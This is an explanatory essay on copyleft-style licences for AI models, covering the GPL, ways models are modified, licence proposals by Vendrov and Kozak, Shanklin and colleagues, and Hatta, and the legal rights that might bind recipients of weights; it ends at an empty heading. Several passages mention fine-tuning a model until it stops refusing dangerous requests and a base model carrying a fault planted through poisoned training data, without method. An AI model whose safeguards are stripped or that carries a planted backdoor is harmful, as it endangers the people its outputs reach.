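# Copyleft-Style Licences for AI Models

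## Copyleft and the idea of a compatible network of models

Copyleft software licences let anyone copy, change and share a program, provided that the versions they distribute carry the same terms. Richard Stallman developed copyleft in the 1980s for GNU, a project to write a free operating system. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL), first published in 1989, with a third version in 2007. The main alternative in open software is a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which lets people release changed versions under other terms, including closed commercial ones.

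AI developers use existing software licences and have also written their own. They usually publish a model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can alter them and pass the altered copy on, so a popular model soon has many modified versions. A copyleft-style licence might let people distribute a modified model only if it stays compatible with the other copies in use. The GPL contains no such condition, but a licence of this kind would have to borrow or replace the GPL's legal mechanism.

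### How the GPL works

Whoever writes a program holds the copyright in it, automatically in most countries, and others generally need permission to copy, change or distribute it. The GPL is a standing offer of that permission, with conditions. The preamble to the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) describes how the developer first asserts copyright and then offers the licence.

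Suppose a programmer publishes a text editor under the GPL, and a company wants to sell an improved version.

1. The company downloads the editor and runs it. Nobody has to accept the GPL in order to receive or run a copy.
2. Its engineers add a spell-checker for the company's own staff. The GPL sets no conditions on changes that stay private, and the company need not tell anyone about them.
3. The company starts selling the new version. Handing out copies without permission would infringe the programmer's copyright, and only the GPL gives permission, so the company has to meet its conditions. It must mark the program as changed, with a date. It must license the whole work, spell-checker included, under the GPL to anyone who comes to possess a copy. And it must make the source code available.
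4. Each customer automatically receives a licence from the original licensors to run, change and distribute the program. The company may not charge a royalty for the use of those rights or add any other "further restrictions". A customer who distributes copies in turn takes on the same duties.

The licence in the last step comes directly from the original licensors, so customers keep their permission even if the company breaks the terms and loses its own.

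The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains why Stallman's group did not put its programs in the public domain. If it had, a middleman could have made a few changes and sold the result as a proprietary product, and buyers would have lost the freedom the original author meant them to have.

That freedom has a definition. According to the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a program is free if its users have four freedoms, which the project numbers from zero:

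- freedom 0, to run the program for any purpose;
- freedom 1, to study how it works and change it;
- freedom 2, to redistribute copies;
- freedom 3, to distribute modified versions.

Freedoms 1 and 3 are of little use without the source code, which both the definition and the GPL describe as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. For ordinary software, this is the text that programmers write, not the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. Deliberately scrambled code does not count as source code.

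### Weak, strong and network copyleft

Copyleft licences differ in how much a distributor must share and in what triggers that duty. Blue Oak Council's *The Blue Oak Guide to Copyleft* sorts most of them into families. Under weak copyleft, people who distribute copies must share their changes and additions to the licensed software, but not the rest of a larger program that uses it. For example, the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL) lets a closed program use an LGPL library without opening its own code. Strong copyleft licences, such as the GPL, extend the duty to the larger program.

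Under the GPL, a company that runs a modified program on its own server owes its users no source code, because they never receive a copy of the program. Network copyleft extends the obligation to this case. Section 13 of the *GNU Affero General Public License v3.0* (AGPL), as published by Choose License, requires anyone who modifies the program to offer the source to everyone who uses it over a network, though its wording does not fully cover models run on a server.

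Licence terms are not used consistently, which matters when comparing counts of AI licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of how AI projects handle licences, uses "copyleft" only for the GPL and AGPL and classes the LGPL as "share-alike". The raw labels are even less consistent. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found 765 different licence strings attached to models, datasets and code on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and GitHub, its counterpart for code.

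### What a model release contains and how people change it

A complete release would include the weights, the training data, the code that trains and runs the model, and documentation, usually a "model card" that describes the model's abilities and limits. Most open foundation models come as weights without the training code and data, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The paper examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 425 stated a licence. Permissive licences covered 307, including 223 under Apache 2.0.

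This makes it hard to say what the "source code" of a model is. The GPL relies on a known process for turning source code into a working program. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues that this link was the core of copyleft and that AI models break it. A model's behaviour depends on its code, data and training settings, but also on the random numbers drawn during training, the software tools and the hardware, so someone with all the published materials may still fail to rebuild the same weights. In 2025 slides for FOSDEM, a conference of free-software developers, the Free Software Foundation conceded that the non-software parts of machine learning have no equivalent of source code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, had settled on a compromise in October 2024. Developers must publish the code and weights, but for the data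 they need only provide a description from which a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system. Critics at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends copyleft, replied that a description is not the preferred form for making changes.

The GNU Project treats whatever form a developer changes as the source of that developer's version. A hobbyist who adjusts a downloaded model works on the weights, so the weights would seem to be the source of that version. A laboratory that retrains the model from scratch works on the data and the code. Because the source differs between these cases, a licence for models has to list what a distributor must hand over. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports no settled consensus on how open-source principles apply to weights.

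People change models in several ways, and the ways differ in how much of the original they carry along.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, such as medical questions with good answers. This changes the weights, and the developer typically publishes a full new set.

An adapter is a small add-on file that does a similar job to fine-tuning the whole model, with less computation. One layer of a language model may hold a square table W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million numbers. Training the usual kind of adapter leaves W unchanged and produces two thin tables, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096). When the model runs, the software adds their product to W, so the layer computes with W + BA. The thin tables hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original. Their author can publish them in a file that contains none of the first developer's weights.

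Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision so that the model fits on smaller machines. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a seven-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. The rounding can also change the model's behaviour slightly, though this is not intended.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. The original models may have different licences.

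In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one, using the existing model's outputs or internal signals without copying its weights. This is an awkward case for a GPL-style licence because the GPL defines modifying a work as copying from or adapting it in a way that needs copyright permission. Chae and colleagues point out that models have a much wider range of possible derivatives than software, where terms like "linking" have a fairly definite meaning.

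### Four meanings of "compatible"

A demand that all these descendants stay compatible could mean at least four things.

According to the GNU Project's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL*, two licences are compatible if someone who combines two programs can satisfy both at once. If a developer merges a model under the GPL with one whose licence forbids commercial use, the developer may not distribute the result, because the GPL forbids added restrictions and the other licence requires one. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists similar conflicts between models and the models they derive from, such as a permissively licensed model derived from a strong copyleft one, but cautions that how these software patterns apply legally to models is unsettled.

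Engineers who call models compatible are more likely to mean that the models share a technical interface. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, standardises how models find and use outside tools such as calendars and databases. If a company replaces the model in its office assistant with a fine-tuned copy that no longer writes tool requests in the form the surrounding software requires, the assistant can't use the calendar, even if the licence is in order.

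Traceable origin is a looser kind of compatibility, in which a copy belongs to the network if its ancestry is on record, so that fixes and recalls can reach it. Suppose a developer finds a hidden fault in a base model, planted through poisoned training data, and publishes a corrected version. Someone running a quantised copy of a merge of two fine-tunes of that model needs to know that it may have the same fault, but at present they often would not find out. Chae and colleagues describe a "hidden heritage problem", in which developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models shaped theirs through distillation or synthetic data. Fingerprinting methods try to repair this afterwards by inferring the missing records from the model itself.

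The most ambitious meaning of compatibility concerns behaviour. If the original model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a compatible copy would still refuse, as measured by some stated test.

A model can meet some criteria for compatibility and fail others. Someone might fine-tune a GPL-licensed model until it stops refusing anything, then publish it under the GPL with its training data and a full account of the changes. The new model would have the same licence as the original and a clear origin, and existing tools would probably still work with it, but its safeguards would be gone. A closed commercial version of the original model could keep every safeguard but breach the licence.

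### Why the GPL permits incompatible forks

The GPL secures only one of these four kinds of compatibility, the sameness of terms. Its conditions cover licences, notices and source code, but not what a modified program does. The requirement to mark a program as changed helps a little with tracing, but the GNU Project holds that requiring people to notify anyone in particular would make a program nonfree. The GPL also lets a network shut out modified versions that harm it, but it doesn't require people who modify a program to keep it fit for the network.

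The GPL deliberately does not require modified versions to go through the original author. In its answers to questions about version 2 of the licence, the GNU Project rejects such a requirement because it would fail once the author lost interest and would stop users from helping one another. The project also disagrees that many versions would cause confusion. In its experience, people made many versions of its text editor, Emacs, and users could tell them apart.

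A fork is a version developed separately from the original, and the right to fork holds even when the original developer objects. In 2026 a project called Euro-Office forked OnlyOffice, an office suite released under the AGPL with an extra clause about keeping its logo, and removed the branding. Slashdot's *FSF to OnlyOffice* quotes OnlyOffice's chief executive, Lev Bannov, complaining that the issue was the provisions "we, as the authors, have included". The Free Software Foundation answered that the logo clause was a further restriction that recipients could remove, according to devtake's *The FSF just told OnlyOffice it can't use AGPLv3 to block forks*.

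The Open Source Initiative's *User beware* describes a case about the database Neo4j in which a US court accepted a different reading from the foundation's, that the ban on further restrictions binds licensees but not the original licensor. On that reading a model developer could add an enforceable compatibility clause to the AGPL, whereas on the foundation's anyone could delete it. It would be rash to rest a safety measure on this disagreement, and the foundation also objects to altered versions of its licences circulating under the original names. A network licence would therefore have to be a new licence. The Free Software Foundation's *Protecting free software against confusing additional restrictions* allows people to reuse the GPL's terms in a new licence only if they give it another name and leave out the preamble.

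A network requirement would also reverse part of the GPL's purpose. The GPL limits what a distributor can withhold from other people, whereas a network requirement limits what a changed version may be. The GNU Project says that a program is not free if people may make only those changes that someone else considers improvements. A test of interfaces or safeguards run by a licence steward (the body that publishes a licence and may judge compliance with it) looks very similar. Copyleft also restricts people, but it does so to protect the same four freedoms for the next recipient. A network requirement protects other things, such as the convenience of users or the safety of people who never use the model, and needs to be justified on those grounds.

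The GNU definition would probably tolerate a milder version, in which a licence lets anyone distribute an incompatible model under a different name. The definition accepts rules that require people to rename a modified version or remove a logo, as long as these do not in practice prevent release. Users would then know what they were getting, but the rule would not stop a dangerous copy from spreading.

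### What exists and what people have proposed

Copyleft is widely used for software. Shared protocols for AI systems also exist, but developers follow them because the specifications are published and they want their products to work with others. Hatta finds that current frameworks for open AI set rules for what each system must disclose but none for connections between systems.

The closest existing licences to a network licence are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, which forbid listed uses of a model, such as unlawful discrimination. Their open variants, the OpenRAILs, contain a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to impose at least the same use restrictions on the next recipient. The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, notes that they pass on only these restrictions and do not require a derived model to carry the same licence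 as a whole. It suggests a copyleft variant as a possible extension. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes an April 2026 post in which the foundation called RAILs nonfree and unethical, partly because they do not give users the training inputs, settings and source code they would need to control a model.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that would record a model's ancestry and the origin of its safety training, along with licences written for open-weight models. Hatta proposes that each version of a self-modifying AI system pass on a technical property instead of a licence term. Outsiders would have to be able to rebuild and check each version, which Hatta describes as a research target that no existing design demonstrably meets. A 2021 proposal would have made safety conditions spread from model to model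 in the way the GPL's terms do. No published licence makes the right to distribute a modified model depend on a test of whether it is compatible with the other copies.

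## Choosing what modified models must preserve

A licence that sets conditions on modified models has to name what those models must keep. The GPL protects access to source code and the freedom to use it. For AI models, people have suggested protecting safety practices, openness about training, or the ability of outsiders to rebuild a model and check it. None of these proposals has become a finished licence.

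### Safety duties that spread like the GPL

Vendrov and Kozak proposed spreading safety conditions from model to model in *A Viral License for AI Safety*, a 2021 post on an effective altruism forum. They asked whether a licence could pass on a property such as "safe", or at least "audited by an AI safety org", as the GPL passes on openness. AI research builds on earlier code and, increasingly, on pre-trained models, and developers release nearly all of it under permissive licences. If most of that shared material carried safety duties, whoever built the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work, would probably use some of it and so take on the duties.

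The post offers a menu of possible clauses:

- Anyone who builds on the code or the pre-trained model must publish the results under the same licence or a more restrictive one. This "virality" clause makes the others spread.
- A company that reaches a certain degree of success must give away part of its earnings, either to the wider world, to offset unemployment and inequality, or to AI safety organisations.
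- A developer must stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to building AGI and start helping it. OpenAI made this promise in its charter, with a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.
- Developers must submit to some kind of outside audit. The auditor could be a company, an academic group or a regulator, though the post concedes that the clause is hard to apply until such a body exists.
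- Developers must check a model before they release it. They could show it to a safety researcher from a pool of reviewers. Or they could give the community a week's notice and a detailed description, while holding back the exact code and weights.
- Developers must follow a fixed list of practices, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.
- Developers commit themselves to broad principles, such as protecting privacy, human rights and the welfare of animals.
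- Later versions of the licence bind people who received the model under an earlier version.

The virality clause is stricter than the GPL because it requires developers to publish their results, whereas the GPL lets people keep private changes private. But it is looser about added restrictions. The GPL forbids them, so every copy carries the same terms, while this clause lets each developer add more. One laboratory could require users to keep logs for auditors, and another could forbid such logs on privacy grounds. Nobody could then distribute a merge of the two models without breaking one of the licences. A licence for a network of copies would do better to fix the terms and let only the steward change them.

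That would give the steward a good deal of power, especially if later versions were binding. Under the GPL, an author can add the words "or any later version", and recipients may then choose the newer terms. Vendrov and Kozak consider a stricter rule under which the latest version always applies, because many important safety measures probably do not exist yet. A company that built a product on a model in 2027 might then face a new testing duty in 2029. Vendrov and Kozak concede that this rule would probably hurt adoption and enforcement, perhaps enough to make it impractical.

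To judge breaches, they suggest a committee of respected people from AI safety and policy. The committee could maintain an automated "alignment benchmark", a test of whether a system behaves as it should, and run new code against it, so that it would not have to decide every case by hand. A licence with such a benchmark would come close to requiring compatible behaviour, but the proposal does not specify what the benchmark would measure. For a drastic violation, they consider a term that would oblige all participants to stop publishing work based on the licensed material.

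The broad principles would be harder to test than a model's behaviour. Vendrov and Kozak observe that environmental treaties seem to have worked best when they set specific milestones. But the Helsinki Accords, which were not a treaty, still gave legitimacy to Soviet dissidents. They would therefore include both principles and enforceable clauses, and mark clearly which is which. One reader doubted that anyone could make the principles clear enough for a lawyer to decide whether his employer was obeying them. Principles that ruled out particular uses would also stop the licence from counting as open source because, as Chae and colleagues point out, the Open Source Initiative's definition prohibits discrimination against fields of endeavour.

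### Whether companies would accept the duties

Another reader of the post predicted that companies would avoid the licence altogether. This reader argued that large companies take great care not to use GPL code and write closed versions instead. The big technology firms could easily do the same with AI, in this reader's view, because they have more data and AI engineers than anyone else.

One of the authors replied that companies fear the GPL because it prevents them from keeping software proprietary, whereas most of the safety clauses would add only a small overhead. The exception was binding later versions, since companies might feel they were giving a third party control of their future. The critic then agreed that the objection had been too general, and added that even a licence without effective enforcement would put a reminder about safety at the top of every project.

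The reply is convincing for audits, red-teaming and release checks, which take time and money but leave the product closed. It is less convincing for the other options, such as a duty to publish results, which would expose what companies most want to keep secret. A third reader claimed that firms would keep all their profits, but this is hard to reconcile with the clause on sharing a windfall.

A company choosing a model also compares it with the alternatives, many of which have permissive licences with almost no conditions. If an Apache-licensed model is nearly as good as one that carries safety duties, even a small duty is a reason to choose the Apache-licensed one. Safety duties would spread only while the model carrying them was enough better than its permissively licensed rivals to justify the trouble of complying. The developers who chose a rival would probably include those least willing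 to accept an audit. Vendrov and Kozak themselves ask whether such licences might deter friendly developers without affecting malicious ones.

They also call for an organisation with the resources to sue violators. Cason Schmit, Meg Doerr and Jennifer Wagner have proposed combining copyleft with the methods of "patent trolls", firms that make their money by suing over patents, according to another forum post, *How to troll for good*.

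### Openness that passes from training code to models

Programmers who publish copyleft code complain instead that companies train models on it and keep the models closed. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub claimed to have no copyleft obligations for training Copilot, their coding assistant, or for the model itself. In June 2021, the Software Freedom Conservancy asked them for legal references supporting this claim and received none. Hong (2026), in *Histomat of F/OSS*, calls this gap a "training loophole". Network copyleft closed a similar gap for programs run on servers, and Hong wants a "training copyleft" to do the same for models.

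*The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a licence of this kind, the Contextual Copyleft AI licence (CCAI). If a company trained a coding model on a library published under the CCAI, the licence would treat the model as a derivative work of the library. The company would then have to make key information about the model's architecture (its internal design) and training data freely available, according to Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development*. DigiconAsia's *Digital ethics researchers propose copyleft licensing for AI models* (2026) reports that no final licence text exists, so the required level of detail is still undecided.

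Creative Commons, which publishes standard licences for creative works, reads its own ShareAlike licences in a partly similar way. If developers base a model on ShareAlike material and share the model publicly, they would have to put it under the same licence as the material to follow the condition. This becomes awkward when a model is trained on several sources. Wikipedia's text is under one ShareAlike licence, and many other works are under a version that also forbids commercial use. A model trained on both would need two conflicting licences, and code under CCAI might add a third.

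Shanklin and colleagues ask whether current copyright law would support their licence, whether the policy reasons for copyleft in ordinary software also apply to AI, and how the benefits and risks compare between the two. They find that the licence would give programmers more control over their code, encourage open-source AI, and discourage open-washing, which means marketing a system as open while keeping important parts closed.

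Digital Watch reports that the licence may be feasible if training on open-source software is not fair use, the American rule that lets people use copyrighted work for some purposes without permission. A copyright licence grants permission, so people who don't need permission can ignore its terms. Creative Commons accepts this limit for its own licences, and believes there are strong arguments that most training of generative models is fair use. Hollich (2026), in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, lists US rulings for and against fair use. Even if training needs permission, a court would have to accept that a model is a derivative work of its training data, a claim that McCabe (2026) argues against in *Shadow Derivatives*.

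This dependence on fair use also works against the aim of encouraging open AI. CCAI would bind developers only where the law requires permission for training, and where it does, they would also need permission for everything else in the training set. A rich company can buy those permissions more easily than a small open project can.

Where the law allows training, it may still forbid publishing the data. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of data information*, the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining let developers copy protected works but not post them on the internet. If CCAI required publishing the full training set, many open developers could not legally comply. Requiring only a description of the data would avoid this problem but achieve less, at least in Europe, because the EU's AI Act already requires training-data summaries for general-purpose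 models, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* notes.

Shanklin and colleagues think the licence strikes a fair balance only if regulation deals with the risks of open-source AI, which they consider higher than those of ordinary open software, especially the risk of misuse. Digital Watch mentions rules against manipulative or deceptive uses as an example. The condition matters because CCAI, like the GPL, does not govern how a model behaves, so a copy with its safeguards removed would still comply if it were fully disclosed. If the licence encouraged open models, people would also have more models to remove safeguards from.

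CCAI also gives power to the people who wrote the training code, not to the model's developer. A laboratory that wanted modified copies of its model to stay compatible could use CCAI for this only if it also held rights in some of the training material.

### Models that outsiders can rebuild

Hatta doubts that licence terms alone can do for AI what they did for software, partly because AI tools can now easily rewrite copyleft code into versions without its obligations. Hatta argues that the GPL worked because recipients could rebuild a program from its source code. The consultancy inno3 describes a growing view that a model's weights are its machine instructions, and that the data and training scripts are its source code. But a user who receives all these files cannot tell from reading them whether the scripts and data produced the weights.

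Free-software projects can settle this for ordinary programs with reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, is among the projects that have worked on this for years. If someone tampers with the machine that compiles a program, other people who compile the same source will get a different result and notice.

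Hatta wants a similar guarantee for AI, but disclosure alone does not provide it. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades how open a model is. Its highest level covers 17 components, including the raw training data and saved intermediate versions, but even that does not provide the guarantee.

The proposal is for AGI, which Hatta defines as AI that can improve or copy itself, but several of its seven requirements could apply to present models:

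1. The developer lists every input that determines the result. These include the exact training data, the code, the settings, the starting weights and a description of the tools and hardware.
2. The same inputs produce identical weights each time. If this is not feasible, the developer states how large a difference is acceptable and which statistical test will measure it.
3. The developer either ties the build to particular hardware and discloses it, or supplies software that removes the differences between machines.
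4. Independent bodies retrain the model, or at least run it again, and publish cryptographic fingerprints of the results.
5. A system that modifies itself keeps a signed log of every change, to which it can add entries but from which it can delete none.
6. Each modified version is itself reproducible, and outsiders can audit the modification. Hatta offers this as a research target.
7. The whole scheme is affordable.

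Hatta would require AGI systems for government procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine to meet at least the first four requirements, and would add the fifth and sixth as the technology matured. Hatta would not rely on a licence to impose all of these requirements.

### Whether exact retraining is practical

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The chips that train a model do a huge number of these additions and may order them differently from one run to the next. Each small difference changes the weights, and the next training step starts from those changed weights, so the differences between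 two runs can grow.

The research that Hatta reviews shows that engineers can remove much of this variation. Chen and colleagues recorded the random choices made in training, replayed them, and replaced the parts of the software that gave varying results. They reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab studied why a language model can give different answers to the same question even with random sampling switched off. The main cause was that the number of requests the computer handles together varies, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. With software that fixes the order, a model with about eight billion weights gave identical answers in 1,000 runs, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the slowdown to about 34% and helped extend the method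 to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts.

Another project, LLM-42, makes the computation exact only for the requests that need it, so the overhead depends on how many do. This would suit a licence well, because a steward could require exact results during a compliance test and let the model run at full speed the rest of the time.

These results suggest that exact rebuilding is possible in principle, but none of them involved retraining a frontier model from scratch. PyTorch, a common training framework, does not guarantee identical results across different kinds of chip or PyTorch releases. A verifier may therefore need the same hardware and software as the original developer, and those will be harder to find over time.

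Cost is a larger obstacle. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. Assume that a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. To repeat the training of a seven-billion-weight model on two trillion tokens, a verifier needs

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations,

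which is about 58,000 chip-hours, or roughly $120,000. For a model that has a trillion weights, uses all of them for every token and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and the bill is about $170 million. Any loss of speed from making the training exact would come on top.

A well-funded university group could occasionally pay for the smaller check, but hardly anyone would spend $170 million to verify a downloaded model. Hatta agrees that, at 2026 prices, full reproducibility of a trillion-parameter model is not a meaningful demand on most developers. The proposal would start with small models for particular fields, and verifiers could rebuild samples of a training run instead of the whole run. Hatta answers the objection that such duties would favour rich incumbents by saying that the duties should grow with the size of the model.

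A licence for modified models could ask for much less than this. To check a modified model, a verifier only has to repeat the steps that turned the original into the new version, not the original's training. If the model was quantised or averaged with another, a verifier who has the original weights and the exact recipe can usually repeat the calculation in minutes or hours. Fine-tuning takes longer to repeat and requires the training examples, which a hospital, for instance, could not publish if they came from patient records.

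An exact rebuild also proves only where a model came from, not that it is safe. If someone trains a model to give instructions for making poisons and publishes every input, others can reproduce that model bit for bit, although they could at least find the dangerous examples in the training data.

### How the proposals compare

The proposals differ in what they preserve, who pays for it and which meaning of compatibility they serve.

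| Proposal | What it preserves | Who bears the cost | Compatibility it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety licence (Vendrov and Kozak) | Safety practices and outside checks | Developers who build on the model; whoever funds the auditors and the steward | Terms, if developers add no conflicting ones; behaviour, if the steward has a good benchmark |
| CCAI (Shanklin and colleagues) | Openness about the model's design and training data | Developers who train on the code and lose secrecy; the public, if people misuse open models | Terms, and to some extent traceable origin |
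| Reproducible builds (Hatta) | The ability of outsiders to rebuild and check a model | Developers, through record-keeping and slower computation; verifiers, through repeated training | Traceable origin |

None of them would ensure that a modified model still works with the same tools as the original. Hatta would leave the connections between AI systems to openly governed protocols.

The proposals conflict over how much developers should disclose. Hatta would have developers publish the exact training data. Vendrov and Kozak think full public transparency is probably not feasible, because malicious people would learn too much about how a system works.

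The conflict is milder for modified versions of an open-weight model, since the weights are already public. A licence could require each distributor to name the original model, publish the steps that produced the new version and run the steward's behaviour test. Distributors could usually meet these duties without retraining the original or disclosing its data. The steward could then trace every change made since the original release, but a fault in the original that the test missed could pass into every copy.

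## Finding legal rights that bind the people who receive a model

A licence can require everyone who changes a model to publish their steps and pass a test, but people who already have the weights can ignore it unless the developer holds some legal right against them. The GPL relies on copyright, but whether copyright covers model weights is doubtful in the United States and unsettled in most other places. Anyone drafting a model licence therefore also has to consider database rights, trade secrets, patents, trade marks and contract.

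### Why copyleft needs a right to withhold

In *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, a University of Amsterdam study, Szkalej and Senftleben (2024) attribute copyleft's force to copyright, because recipients who ignore the conditions have no permission to copy. This applies whether or not they agreed to the licence, since a recipient who rejects the licence has no permission from it.

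Copyleft depends on copyright. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) points out that software outside copyright is in the public domain, so nobody can attach copyleft or any other licence terms to it.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a model under a licence that requires modified versions to pass a safety test. Ana accepts the terms on the laboratory's website, downloads the weights and posts a copy elsewhere without the licence. Ben downloads Ana's copy, trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests and publishes the result. The laboratory can sue Ana for breaking her agreement, but it mainly wants to stop Ben, who never agreed to the licence.

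### Whether weights have an author

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that US copyright probably does not cover model weights.

Copyright may not protect a model's weights, because they may lack a human author. The US Copyright Office requires that a person exercised "creative control" over a work and actually formed its expressive elements. It compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, since the user describes what the picture should show but the machine determines how to show it. Henderson and Lemley think that training a model is similar. Developers choose the data and the method, but the training process sets billions of numbers, and no person decides that one weight should be 0.1 and the next 1.2.

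The other reason is that weights are functional. US copyright excludes any procedure, process, system or method of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Copying compiled software infringes copyright, even though it is also a long string of numbers that makes a machine do something. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights differ because a compiler translates text that a programmer wrote, so the programmer's expression survives in the result, whereas weights are not translated from any such text.

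The best argument for authorship is that developers make choices during training. They select and filter data, write example answers, adjust settings and discard runs they dislike. A camera also works automatically, yet the US Supreme Court held in 1884 that a portrait of Oscar Wilde had an author, because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light. The photographer's choices are visible in the photograph, though, while a developer who adds a thousand medical examples cannot foresee how they will change any particular weight. The developer's choices mostly shape how the model behaves, so the objection about function applies again. The argument is stronger for a small model that a few people trained on examples they wrote themselves, though even then the clearest expression is in the examples. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data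 Compression*, leave open whether choosing data, algorithms and parameters is enough for authorship.

Recent decisions on AI authorship have not settled the matter. The US Copyright Office reaffirmed in January 2025 that copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court agreed that March in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. However, Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, so the appeals court did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough. FSFE reports a similar position in the European Union. In a 2024 survey, most member states thought existing law was adequate, and the states acknowledged that copyright can cover partly AI-generated work if the human contribution was significant.

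The United Kingdom is an exception because its 1988 copyright act protects some computer-generated works that have no human author. The act treats whoever made the arrangements needed to create the work as its author, which fits a laboratory that organises a training run. The laboratory would still have to show that a file of weights is a literary work or belongs to another protected category, and the government has consulted on abolishing the rule. In China, the Beijing Internet Court accepted in 2023 that a man owned copyright in an AI-generated image because he had chosen the prompts and settings. A laboratory could cite that reasoning, although a picture is much more obviously expressive than a table of numbers.

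If copyright did cover the weights, the laboratory could stop Ben wherever the law recognised that copyright, because he would have copied and adapted the weights without permission, whatever Ana had told him.

### Copyright in the rest of the release

Developers usually own copyright in the documentation and in the code that runs the model, but this gives them little control over the weights, because other programs can usually run them. Henderson and Lemley add that if a developer made weights that worked only with its own software, others could reverse-engineer the format. US courts have been willing to allow this for compatibility.

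Henderson and Lemley imagine a more devious option, in which a developer trains a model to memorise text that the developer owns, then argues that anyone who copies the model also copies the text. They doubt that AI companies would try this, because authors are using the same argument to sue those companies. A volunteer project that had trained only on its own or freely licensed material would have less to fear from such lawsuits.

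But Ben could train the model until it forgot the text. A court might also refuse to help a developer who uses copyright in a poem to control something that copyright does not cover. In *Alcatel v. DGI*, a US appeals court found that a company had misused its copyright by licensing its telephone software only for use with its own equipment, which gave it control over hardware that its copyright did not cover.

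### Investment and the EU database right

Since 1996 the European Union has had a right that protects investment instead of authorship. Someone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it for 15 years. Franceschelli and colleagues suggest that this right could arguably cover a model's weights, because they are a collection of numbers that can be retrieved individually.

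The database right binds even people who have not accepted any terms, so it could support real copyleft. The licence for OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, already relies partly on this right to require people who publish an altered version of the database to share it under the same terms.

Weights are harder to classify as a database than maps are. A database must consist of independent items, and the EU's Court of Justice has tested this by asking whether an item keeps its informative value outside the collection. A single weight is uninformative by itself, unlike the location of one café. The court also held in 2004, in a case about horse-racing fixtures, that the investment required for database protection includes money spent on collecting or checking existing data, but not on creating it. Most of the cost of training goes into creating the weights.

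Even if a court overlooked both problems, only makers based in the EU could claim the right, and only for acts there. Henderson and Lemley note that the United States has no separate database right. A French laboratory might be able to stop Ben from publishing in Germany, but not in Texas. The laboratory would also have to show that Ben took a substantial part of its collection, even though fine-tuning may have changed every number slightly.

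### Secrets, inventions and names

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can enforce it even against a stranger who knew, or should have known, that the information came from someone who broke a duty of confidence. If the laboratory had given its weights only to a few partners under confidentiality agreements, it might be able to act against Ben soon after a leak. But once the laboratory releases the weights under a licence that invites everyone to copy and share them, they are no longer secret and trade secret law does not protect them.

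Patents protect inventions, such as a new way of arranging a model's layers, for up to 20 years from filing. They bind everyone in the countries that granted them, including people who arrive at the same idea independently. A developer could therefore license a patented design only to people whose models pass a compatibility test.

Patents are slow and expensive to obtain, though, and US courts reject claims to abstract ideas. In 2025 the appeals court for patent cases applied this rule to patents that merely used ordinary machine learning on a new kind of data. Patents are also badly suited to protecting safeguards. If the laboratory patents a method for making models refuse dangerous requests, Ben can avoid infringing the patent by removing the method. To bind him, the patent would have to cover something he still needs, such as the basic design of the model.

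Trade marks protect names and logos. The laboratory could let people call a modified model "compatible with" its network only if the model has passed the steward's test. It could act against anyone who used this badge misleadingly in trade, whether or not they had accepted a licence. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence also controls names, but it requires the names of derivative models to begin with "Llama", which advertises where a model came from rather than showing that it has passed a test. Ben can still give his model a new name, and trade mark law would then not restrict what he does with the weights.

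### Conditions and promises

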